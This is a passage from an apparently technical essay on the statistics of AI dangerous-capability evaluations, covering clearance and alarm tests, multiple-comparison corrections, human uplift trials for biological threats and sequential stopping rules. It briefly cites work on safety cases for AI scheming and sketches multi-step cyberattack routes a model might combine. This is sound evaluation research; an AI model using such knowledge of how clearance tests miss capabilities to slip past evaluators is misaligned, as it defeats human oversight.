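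The correction makes clearance tests harder to pass. A model at the threshold of p = 0.10 fails 50 trials in a row with probability 0.52%, just above the 0.5% limit, so 50 trials per capability are too few to clear a model of any capability, even if it never succeeds. With 51 trials, a model passes only if it has no successes, and a model with a success rate of 0.02 does that 36% of the time. When Simes's method is used as a single overall test of clearance, its null hypothesis is that the model has all ten capabilities. Rejecting it shows only that at least one is missing, which is very little help in deciding whether to release the model.

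### Specialised and general gains in ability

Evaluators who want one alarm for several capabilities must also decide how to combine the evidence. Suppose they express each of ten results as a score z, the number of standard errors by which the model is above the threshold. For a model exactly at every threshold, the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

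One rule raises the alarm if the largest score is above 2.57, a level that any one score stays below 99.5% of the time and all ten stay below 95% of the time. Another adds up the scores. The sum has a standard deviation of √10 = 3.16, so an alarm at the 5% level needs a sum above 1.645 × 3.16, or 5.2. A third rule adds up the squares of the scores. These are their powers against two kinds of improvement:

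| Improvement in the model | Largest score | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability rises by 3 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| All ten rise by 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

If one capability's score rises by 3, the sum rises by less than one standard deviation, but that score often passes 2.57. If all ten scores rise by 1, no single score stands out, but the sum rises by 10, more than three standard deviations.

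No alarm test is most powerful both when only one capability improves and when all ten improve equally. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test against a particular set of rises δᵢ rejects when the weighted sum of scores Σδᵢzᵢ is large. If only biology improves, the best test uses the biology score alone. That test would have a power of 0.91 against a rise of 3, but it would not use the other nine scores. If all ten capabilities improve equally, the best test uses the unweighted sum of the scores.

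Statisticians who combine p-values from separate studies face the same choice. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, build on Birnbaum's result that every sensible way of combining p-values is optimal against some alternative. They find that summing normal scores is most powerful when every score shifts equally. Using only the smallest p-value, which corresponds to the largest score, is optimal only in an odd case where the other p-values are random but always larger than that one, and they consider this method very hard to justify in practice.

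Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, judge the largest-score test more favourably because they want good power in the worst case, when a few effects are large but nobody knows which. They prove that, for very large numbers of scores, this test gives the highest guaranteed power if all one knows is that at least one effect exceeds a certain size. This seems closer to an evaluator's position. If one unknown capability has risen by 3, the test with the best average power over the ten possibilities rejects when Σexp(3zᵢ) is large. A score one unit higher adds about 20 times as much to that sum, so the largest score usually dominates.

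The best test also depends on how many capabilities have risen. With 10,000 scores, Arias-Castro and colleagues' theory roughly favours the sum of squares when 100 or more have risen and the largest score when ten or fewer have. In between, it favours a method called higher criticism, which searches for a cut-off that more scores exceed than chance would explain. These are loose guides when there are only ten capabilities. The sum of squares can also raise a false alarm, because scores far below the thresholds have large squares too, so evaluators would have to count only the scores above zero.

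A developer that trains a larger model on more data may expect gains in nearly every capability, which favours the sum. Further training on biology papers or computer code is more likely to produce one large gain, which favours the largest score. An evaluator who can't predict the pattern could run both tests at the 2.5% level and raise the alarm if either rejects. The combined test has a power of at least 0.59 against the specialised model and 0.88 against the generally improved one. In each case, that is at most nine percentage points below the power of the better rule, whereas the wrong rule falls more than 40 points below it.

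None of the substitutes for a best test covered in the previous section can remove bias. Lehmann proved that, under certain regularity conditions, no unbiased test exists for the null hypothesis that every capability is at or below its threshold. The largest-score test, for example, can flag a model that has crossed a threshold less often than one that has not. With ten capabilities, it flags 5% of models that are exactly at every threshold, but only about 1.9% of models that are half a standard error past one threshold and far below the other nine.

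### Averages that hide a crossing

The sum test has a more serious problem if a model improves in one field and is weak in the others. Suppose one capability is 3 standard errors above its threshold and the other nine are each 1 below. The largest-score test still flags the model 67% of the time. The sum test flags it only about once in 5,000 tries, because the sum is negative on average.

More trials don't help if the average is the wrong quantity to test. A model with a success rate of 0.30 on one capability and 0.02 on four others averages 0.076. If every threshold is 0.10, a clearance test on the average becomes more likely to clear this model as the number of trials grows, because the true average is below 0.10.

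Safety benchmarks can hide differences in the same way. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examined HELM Safety, which combines several datasets into one score. On three of the four datasets about refusing harmful requests, models passed 92% to 94% of prompts on average, so those datasets hardly separated the models. On the fourth, HarmBench, the researchers found that a single tendency to refuse poorly explained the results of 81 models on 398 prompts. The best one-dimensional statistical model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, which fell to 0.258 with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. This fits with the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found across eight safety benchmarks.

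HarmBench has 56 prompts on chemical or biological harm. A model that complied with all of them and refused everything else would pass 342 of 398 prompts, or 86%, well above the average of 67%. These prompts measure a propensity to refuse rather than a capability, but the same arithmetic applies to an average over capabilities. A threshold for biological weapons concerns a particular attribute, and Stewart and colleagues warn that a composite score can't show which model is safer on a particular attribute, though they accept that it can rank overall safety.

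### Thresholds that need several skills

When a threat requires several skills, more than one combination may be enough. One route into a company network might require a model to find and exploit a software flaw. Another might require it to write convincing phishing messages and then move through the network unnoticed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes drawing a graph of how the relevant capabilities depend on one another, then designing tasks that measure one or several of them.

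Suppose each skill has its own threshold, and a model is dangerous if it has reached all the thresholds on at least one route. To clear the model, evaluators have to show that it lacks at least one skill on every route. The rules for corrections then follow from the two kinds of test:

| | Skills on one route | Different routes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance test | One missing skill is enough, so correct for the number of skills | Every route must be blocked, so no correction |
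| Alarm test | The model must have every skill, so no correction | One open route is enough, so correct for the number of routes |

With two skills per route, evaluators can run each clearance test at the 2.5% significance level. A dangerous model has both skills on some route, so evaluators can clear it only by wrongly finding one of those two skills missing, which happens at most 5% of the time. If each test detects a missing skill with probability 0.80 and the tests are independent, evaluators will clear a model that lacks all four skills 92% of the time and a model that lacks only one skill on each route about 64% of the time. Evaluators who know beforehand which skill is likely to be missing on each route can test only that one at the full 5%.

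This scheme assumes that a shortfall in one skill blocks the route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities may be enough when a suitable workflow combines them, so evaluators should examine how abilities interact as well as testing each one separately. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and a model succeeds at each one half the time. The model falls below a threshold of 0.60 on every step, but it completes the whole attack in 12.5% of attempts, which is above a threshold of 0.10 for the complete task. Strength in one skill can also make up for weakness in another, as when a model exploits flaws unreliably but can find a great many of them. Trials of the complete task capture both effects, though they are slower and successes are rarer. Neither these trials nor tests of separate skills cover routes that evaluators didn't think to include.

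### Correlated capabilities and correlated errors

Models that are good at cyber tasks also tend to be good at other tasks. This correlation affects which improvements are likely, and so whether it is better to test the sum of the scores or the largest score. It does not by itself make the tests dependent, because separate trials on separate tasks can be independent for a given model even if its biology and cyber abilities both come from the same training.

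Test errors are correlated if the tests share tasks, graders or faulty software. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated comparisons between four equally good models that answered the same questions. Without a correction, at least one of the six comparisons was a false positive in 19.2% of runs, compared with 26.5% if the comparisons had been independent. The Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 4.2%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) similarly finds that positive correlation only slightly lowers the 40% chance of at least one false positive in ten tests.

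Positive correlation makes the largest-score test somewhat too cautious, but it can make the sum test badly misleading. If every pair of the ten scores has a correlation of 0.2 and the evaluators assume independence, the sum test's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 16%, because correlated errors cancel out less. Correlated errors mostly help the intersection-union test. Its size stays at or below 5%, and the chance that ten tests with a power of 0.90 all clear a harmless model rises from 35% under independence to as much as 90%.

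Evaluators can estimate the correlation from the data and adjust the cut-off to match, but this takes a fairly large sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared such a method with simpler ones and found no advantage over Šidák in small samples, though the method did better at around 200 items. The paper recommends Šidák for simultaneous confidence intervals with fewer than 100 items.

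### Controlling false discoveries

Corrections such as Bonferroni limit the chance of even one false alarm, which is very strict for an evaluator who screens hundreds of behaviours to find those worth investigating. The false discovery rate is the average share of reported findings that are false, counting the share as zero when nothing is reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this rate for independent tests. It makes the same comparisons as Simes, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and reports the findings with the k smallest p-values. At a rate of 10%, an evaluator who reports 20 findings should expect about two of them to be false.

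In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied searches in which one AI model looks for patterns in another's behaviour. Without statistical control, the searches had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%. The researchers then spent half of each search's budget on finding patterns and the other half on testing them with new queries. They measured the evidence with e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is unlikely to arise by chance. With ten candidate patterns and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 100, while two findings need at least 50 each.

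This method works under any dependence between the patterns and lowered the false discovery rate to around 10%, but it also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. One reason is that evaluators have to set the maximum number of patterns beforehand, and a high maximum means that every pattern needs stronger evidence. The paper's own method, DISCO, uses the number of patterns actually tested, and it made more true discoveries in the experiments.

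A low false discovery rate is a reasonable goal for a list of alarms that evaluators will follow up, but it is too weak a guarantee for clearances. Suppose a model is far below 19 thresholds and above the twentieth, which is for biological weapons. A procedure that cleared the model on all 20 every time would have a false discovery rate of 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would do much better in this case, but a developer that promises only to keep the false discovery rate at 5% has not ruled out wrongly clearing the model on biological weapons every time.

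## Comparing people with and without the model

Some thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, which evaluators can't determine from the model's own success rate alone. For example, Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon refers to significant help for people with basic technical training. Evaluators test such thresholds with uplift trials, in which they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tasks, and compare how many people succeed. Randomising matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more skilled or more determined than people who don't. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a trial covering a large part of an attack can show that the risk is low without assuming that any particular skill is the bottleneck.

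The control group needs a defined set of tools. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured help relative to the tools available in 2023. If the control group could use a current search engine with AI-generated answers, it would already have some of the help the trial is meant to measure.

The threshold can be a difference or a ratio between the success rates with and without the model. If 1% of people succeed without the model, a doubling adds one success per 100 attempts, and if 30% succeed, it adds 30. A regulator who wants to limit the number of successful attacks therefore has reason to prefer a difference. A ratio is more useful when success is much rarer outside the laboratory. If real-world obstacles cut both groups' success rates by the same unknown factor, the ratio stays the same but the difference shrinks.

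### The unknown success rate without the model

Suppose 8 of 50 people succeed with the model's help. Chance alone would produce 8 or more successes only 0.3% of the time if the success rate without help is 5%, but 81% of the time if that rate is 20%. The rate without help is a nuisance parameter, and the control group provides only a noisy estimate of it.

The best way to combine the two groups' results also depends on the unknown rates. Under the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test counts a success in the model group towards an alarm and a success in the control group against it. A control success has 1.6 times the weight of a model-group success when testing 15% with the model and 5% without it against 10% in both groups, but 1.2 times the weight when testing 40% and 20% against 30% in both. The ranking of possible results therefore changes with the rates, so no uniformly most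 powerful (UMP) test exists.

Fisher's exact test removes the unknown rate by treating the total number of successes as fixed, like the earlier comparison with a reference model. If the model makes no difference, every way of distributing the successes among the participants is equally likely. With n₁ people in the model group, n₂ in the control group and t successes in total, the probability that x of the successes are in the model group is

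P(x | t) = C(n₁, x) × C(n₂, t − x)/C(n₁ + n₂, t)

Suppose 4 of 25 people succeed with the model and 1 of 25 without it. If the model has no effect, both groups have the same success rate. Given five successes in total, the probability that exactly four are in the model group is then 0.149, and the probability that all five are is 0.025, whatever that shared rate is. The one-sided p-value is the sum, 0.174, so the fourfold difference in this small trial is not significant.

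If the model makes a difference, the distribution also depends on the odds ratio ρ, the odds of success with the model divided by the odds without it. Multiplying each probability above by ρˣ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the new distribution. A higher x is then always stronger evidence for a higher ρ, so the Karlin-Rubin theorem gives a best test for each total. The combined procedure is the best unbiased test if it randomises at the cut-off to bring the size to exactly 5%, though in practice researchers leave out this step.

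The cancellation works for odds ratios but not for ratios of success rates. A doubling from 5% to 10% is an odds ratio of 2.1, while a doubling from 40% to 80% is an odds ratio of 6. This doesn't affect an alarm test of whether the model helps at all, because equal rates always give an odds ratio of 1. But a clearance test against a doubling still depends on the control rate, so evaluators have to use an approximation or check the test's size at every plausible control rate.

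### Why Fisher's test is so strict in small trials

Without a random draw to decide borderline results, Fisher's test often has a false-alarm rate well below 5%. In a trial with 25 people per group and five successes in total, only a 5–0 split is significant. With four or fewer successes, no result can be significant, because even a 4–0 split has a p-value of 0.055. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, about 90% of trials this size have four or fewer successes, and the overall false-alarm rate is only 0.24%.

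This strictness reduces power. If the model triples the success rate from 5% to 15%, the trial detects the increase only 15% of the time. The lottery would bring the false-alarm rate back up to 5%, but partly by giving a false alarm in one in twenty trials in which nobody succeeded. Barnard's exact test is a more practical alternative. It doesn't fix the total number of successes, and it controls the false-alarm rate at whichever common success rate makes false alarms most likely. It is usually more powerful than Fisher's test in small trials.

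### How many people it takes to rule out a doubling

Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the model in fact makes no difference, and 5% of people succeed in both groups. In a clearance test, the developer has to show that the ratio is below 2. With n people per group, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed ratio is approximately

√(2 × 0.95/(0.05n)) = √(38/n)

For 80% power at the 5% level, the distance between no effect and a doubling, ln 2 = 0.693, has to equal 2.49 standard errors. This gives

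n = 38 × (2.49/0.693)² ≈ 490

The trial needs about 980 people, of whom only about 49 will succeed. The same formula gives these approximate group sizes for other rates and thresholds:

| Success rate in both groups | To rule out a 1.5-fold increase | To rule out a doubling | To rule out a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,450 | 2,550 | 1,010 |
| 5% | 1,430 | 490 | 195 |
| 20% | 300 | 100 | 40 |

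When the control rate is 5%, a rise of 5 percentage points is the same size as a doubling, but ruling out a fixed rise of 5 points takes only about 235 people per group. Ruling out a doubling takes more people because the limit is twice the estimated control rate, which also doubles any error in that estimate.

Planning such a trial requires guessing the control rate, and a wrong guess can reduce the trial's power. If the true rate is 2.5%, a trial with 490 people per group has 54% power instead of 80%. A small real effect also makes the test harder to pass. A model that raises the success rate from 5% to 6.5% is well below the threshold but would pass only about half the time.

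### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, which would tend to hide a real effect, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

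The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the models had no effect, at least four of the nine successes would fall in the model group 76% of the time, so the p-value from Fisher's test is 0.76. The result would have been significant only if at least eight of the nine had been in the model group.

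The researchers had planned for far more successes. They assumed rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, for which about 75 people per group give 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control rate the trial found, it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. They took only the control rate from the data and chose the odds ratios themselves, which avoids the fallacy of computing power from the observed effect. Before they knew who had been in which group, they also replaced their registered test, which relies on a normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test because the counts were low.

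This was an alarm test, so the lack of a significant result does not clear the models. A clearance test on the same counts, using a standard large-sample method, rules out a tripling of the completion rate at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.01) but not a doubling (p ≈ 0.07), even though slightly fewer people succeeded with the models than without them.

To get more from the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that assumes the effects on different tasks are related and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that the AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) The interval excludes a threefold or fivefold increase on a typical task, but not a 1.5-fold or twofold increase. It also includes no effect. If the uncertainty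 followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the same interval, the probability that the models more than double the success rate would be about 13%.

For the three core tasks together, the same model gives an estimated ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, which again excludes a tripling but not a doubling. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Other versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates, though.

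One of the five tasks, growing cells, came close to significance by itself. With the models, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% without them (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). But attendance comes after randomisation, so if the models affected who kept coming, the regular attenders in the two groups may differ in other ways too. Neither result would pass a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes, which requires a p-value of 0.0125 or less. The researchers decided against a correction because each task reflects a separate skill. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats one significant result out of four as a conclusion about the whole workflow.

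### What intermediate steps add and what they cost

Many more people reach an intermediate step than finish. If 40% of both groups reach a step, ruling out a doubling at that step takes about 40 people per group instead of 490. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps in four of the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further. These 21 results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people took part throughout and most had to complete one step before attempting the next.

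Progress on early steps may not lead to finishing the task. In one task, people with the models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at similar rates. The time to first request seems to reflect activity more than ability. The model group did worse than the control group at only one step, which was completing that task. A model could also help mainly with the last steps, and a test that stopped halfway would then miss the danger. Evaluators who use an intermediate step as the main outcome therefore need evidence about how often people who reach it go on to finish, and whether the model changes that rate.

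Graded scores give a trial more power than pass/fail results because they keep information that a pass mark discards. If scores follow a normal distribution and about 10% of people pass, counting only passes and failures keeps about a third of the information about a small shift in the average, so the trial needs about three times as many people to detect it. But the average can rise because weak participants become mediocre, even if nobody gets close to the level at which an attack would work.

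Differences between participants also reduce power. Walsh (2024) describes a RAND Corporation study in which 15 teams of three planned biological attacks on paper. An extra team with long experience of language models scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams, and RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Evaluators can reduce this noise by testing participants beforehand and adjusting for the results. If the earlier score correlates at 0.6 with the final one, the adjustment cuts the number of participants needed by 36%.

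### OpenAI's early study and the Bonferroni dispute

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used graded scores as its main measure. The study had 100 participants, 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and expert graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. With GPT-4, the average score was 0.88 points higher for the biology experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift and reported that none of the differences were statistically significant.

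That verdict depended on a Bonferroni correction. The study had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. If the correction covered all of them, each needed a p-value of 0.001 or less. With 25 people per group, the smallest effect a test can detect with 80% power is then about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 without a correction. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

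Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction was a mistake because the study had an obvious main question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. The correction protects against searching through many unrelated comparisons for one that looks significant. He was right that a single main question needs only one test, and OpenAI wrote that missing a danger may be far worse than a false alarm. But his case would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as the main outcome in advance, because an analyst who picks the most striking of five measures afterwards does need a correction.

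Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so a few strong people in one group could have affected every comparison. He also pointed out that on one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.17 for those counts, as in the example above. OpenAI used Barnard's test for these comparisons and found nothing significant either.

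Removing the correction would not have settled whether GPT-4 was dangerous. A significant result would have shown that the model helped, but OpenAI had no agreed figure for how much help would matter. A clearance test would have needed such a figure as its margin. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points was only just significant at the 5% level, the data were also compatible with a gain of nearly 1.8. Walsh also notes that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so help with the later stages might not have shown up in the scores.

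### Anthropic's trials with experts

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran a trial in which experts wrote a detailed plan for making a difficult virus. The trial took too long to run with the final model, so participants used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. Anthropic relied on automated tests to show that the two versions were equally capable. Participants scored substantially higher than with previous models and made fewer critical errors, but the remaining errors made their plans unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold.

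The average of 5.6 critical failures was above both the original cut-off of 4.5 and the later one of 1.8, but an average from a small group is uncertain. If there were ten participants and their results had a standard deviation of 3, the lower 95% confidence bound would be about 3.9. The trial would then pass a clearance test with the later cut-off but fail one with the original, so the revision could change the result even though the average is above both cut-offs.

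Anthropic's trials with Opus 4.6 tested a model from 2026, but one had only twenty participants. If such a trial puts ten people in each group and nobody succeeds without the model, at least four must succeed with it for Fisher's test to give a significant result. A model that raised the success rate from zero to 30% would produce that result only 35% of the time.

Larger trials take longer, and newer models may appear before they finish. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The trial provides little evidence for or against that judgement, since it tested older models and its participants were novices.

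## Deciding during the test when to stop

A developer may replace a model before a long test of it finishes, and every trial of a hard task requires computing time and expert grading. Evaluators therefore have good reason to look at results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. This raises the error rates unless the test is designed for it.

### What happens when evaluators keep checking a p-value

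In a clearance test, the p-value is the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would succeed as rarely as the tested model did, or more rarely. Suppose the threshold is p = 0.10 and a developer checks after every trial, clearing the model as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less. A model at the threshold then gets one chance after another:

| Trials completed | Successes allowed | Chance of a false clearance so far |
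|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 10.3% |
| 89 | 4 | 11.5% |
| 103 | 5 | 12.4% |

Each row would be a valid test at the 5% level if the developer had planned that number of trials and looked only once. A reader who sees "4 successes in 89 trials" can't tell whether the developer did that or checked repeatedly and chose when to stop. The total chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis also keeps growing as the checks continue. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

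### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald designed a test that allows a check after every trial. It tracks the likelihood ratio between two stated success rates. For a model that is either at the threshold (p = 0.10) or clearly harmless (p = 0.02), the ratio after s successes and f failures is

Λ = (0.02/0.10)ˢ × (0.98/0.90)ᶠ = 0.2ˢ × 1.089ᶠ

The evaluators clear the model once Λ is high enough, stop without clearing it once Λ is low enough, and otherwise run another trial. If α is the accepted chance of clearing a model at 0.10 and β is the accepted chance of not clearing one at 0.02, Wald's upper and lower boundaries for Λ are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19.

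The upper boundary limits the chance of clearing a model at the threshold (p = 0.10) to at most 5.3%. Every sequence of results that ends in clearance is at least 19 times as probable at p = 0.02 as at p = 0.10, so the total chance of clearing the harmless model (p = 0.02) is at least 19 times the chance of clearing the one at the threshold. Since the first chance can't exceed 1, the second can't exceed 1/19.

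A clean run reaches 19 after 35 trials. A success divides Λ by 5, and it takes about 19 further failures to make up for that:

| Successes so far | Clearance at trial | Stop without clearance if the latest success came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 |

If the first two attempts succeed, Λ falls to 0.04, which is below 1/19, so the test stops without clearing the model. Stopping this way shows that the results fit a rate of 0.10 much better than a rate of 0.02. It doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold, because a model with a rate of 0.06 could easily produce the same results.

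Wald derived his boundaries as if Λ always landed exactly on one of them, but in practice it jumps past. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that his boundaries therefore guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, and one of them can exceed its target. Boundaries of 1/α and β, here 20 and 1/20, keep both error rates within 5% and in this example require just one more clean trial. Wald's looser boundaries also keep both rates within 5% here, with an exact false-clearance rate of 4.9% and a 3.0% chance of failing to clear a model with p = 0.02. Fischer and Ramdas also show how to enlarge the factors in Λ just enough to offset the expected overshoot, which never makes the stricter version of the test longer.

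### How much it saves

For a fair comparison, the fixed test should have about the same error rates. The shortest fixed test with both error rates at or below 5% takes 89 trials and clears the model if it succeeds 4 or fewer times.

| True success rate p | Cleared by the sequential test | Its average number of trials | Cleared by 89 fixed trials | Cleared by 50 fixed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
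| 0 | 1.00 | 35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 55 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 77 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.049 | 38 | 0.050 | 0.034 |

The sequential test needs 55 trials on average for a model with p = 0.02, instead of 89, or 39% fewer. This is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential procedure, which gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Compared with the 50-trial test, the sequential test takes five more trials on average at p = 0.02 but clears the model 97% of the time instead of 74%.

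Evaluators can get part of the saving without new theory. The 50-trial test allows only one success, so they can stop at the second without changing either error rate. This shortens the test to about 20 trials on average for a model at the threshold. The saving is much smaller for a harmless model, which still needs 45 trials on average at p = 0.02.

The sequential test saves trials on average, but an evaluator with a fixed budget may care more about the maximum. If the money runs out after 75 trials and any undecided model stays restricted, the false-clearance rate falls slightly, to 4.3%, but the power at p = 0.02 falls from 97% to 85%. A fixed test of 76 trials has 93% power. The fixed test is better if the evaluator can afford 76 trials but no more, and gains nothing by finishing early. Running trials in parallel also weakens the case for sequential testing, because 89 simultaneous attempts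 take no longer than one. Sequential tests are most useful when grading is expensive or trials have to run one after another.

### Shortest at two rates, long in between

Fischer and Ramdas state the classical optimality result, which Wald proved with Jacob Wolfowitz. Among all tests whose error rates at the two stated success rates are no higher than those of the sequential probability ratio test, none has a smaller expected number of trials at either rate. This comparison includes fixed tests and tests with other stopping rules. The result is the sequential counterpart of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and it is strong because a single test minimizes the expected number of trials under both hypotheses.

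The result covers only those two rates. At p = 0.05, the failures push Λ up about as fast as the successes pull it down, so it drifts between the boundaries for a long time. The average in the example is 77 trials, still below 89, but a single run has no maximum length. In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest expected length in the worst case, at whichever success rate makes the test longest. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how his theorems established the basic structure of tests that minimise expected length at one chosen rate between the two. An exact solution needs heavy computation, but *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) notes that researchers can now calculate one for success-or-failure trials by working backwards from the last possible trial.

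Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, did this for several pairs of rates. These are their results for 0.05 against 0.15, with the true rate at the least favourable value in between:

| | Both errors 5% | Both errors 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 93 | 322 |
| Sequential probability ratio test, average | 72 | 388 |
| Sequential probability ratio test, 99th percentile | 269 | 1,502 |
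| Kiefer-Weiss test, average | 65 | 246 |
| Kiefer-Weiss test, 99th percentile | 134 | 397 |

At 5% errors, Wald's test is still shorter than the fixed test on average, but one run in a hundred takes nearly three times as long. When the errors have to be very small, it takes longer on average too. The Kiefer-Weiss test also has a hard maximum of 182 trials in the first column.

Novikov and colleagues add that the test's length at these in-between rates has limited practical importance, since either test then gives each verdict about half the time. For capability thresholds, the length seems to matter more than that, because trials cost money whatever the verdict and developers whose models are approaching a threshold will often be testing in this range. If very small error probabilities are required, the Kiefer-Weiss test looks like the safer choice, though at p = 0.02 it will take somewhat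 more trials than Wald's test, which is the shortest there.

All of this assumes independent trials with one success rate. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (Fauss, Poor and Zoubir, 2026) drops that assumption and limits the expected length for every possible distribution of the data. It finds that the best such test has a fixed length unless the decision to stop is randomized. Evaluators can do better only by ending some runs early at random so that others can continue for longer. Developers would probably object to that for the same reason they would object to a lottery at the cut-off.

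### Pass-fail exams with tasks near the cut-off

Computerised pass/fail exams have used Wald's test for decades. The designers choose one ability level slightly above the pass mark and one slightly below. After each answer, the computer multiplies the likelihood ratio by the probability of that answer at one ability level divided by its probability at the other. Questions can differ in difficulty because each has its own response curve.

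A capability test could place the upper ability at the threshold and the lower one a unit below it. If task difficulty is halfway between the two and discrimination is a = 1.5, a model at the threshold succeeds 68% of the time and one at the lower ability 32%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the lower ability by 2.12, and each success divides it by the same number. Under Wald's boundaries, testers therefore clear the model when it has four more failures than successes, and stop without clearing it when it has four more successes than failures. Both error rates are 4.7%. The test takes an average of 10 trials for a model at either ability and 16 for one halfway between, compared with 21 for a fixed-length test with error rates of at most 5%.

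These exams choose questions near the pass mark, where each answer is most informative about the decision. Spagliardi and colleagues apply a different kind of adaptive test, one that measures ability, to safety benchmarks. After every answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that is most informative at that estimate. On every benchmark where the resulting ranking could closely match the full benchmark's ranking, this cut the number of questions by at least 80%. But the procedure has no cut-off and gives no pass-fail verdict. If a model is far below the threshold, the program soon picks easy questions, which help measure the model's exact level but provide little evidence about whether it could be at the threshold. An evaluator who wants only a verdict should keep choosing tasks near the cut-off, however the model is doing, as long as there are enough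 suitable tasks.

### Evidence that remains valid whenever the test stops

Wald's test requires evaluators to fix both boundaries and keep running trials until they reach one. Real evaluations end for other reasons, such as a release date or a broken server. An e-process allows for such stops. It is an e-value that evaluators update after every trial, and if the null hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1 no matter when or why they stop.

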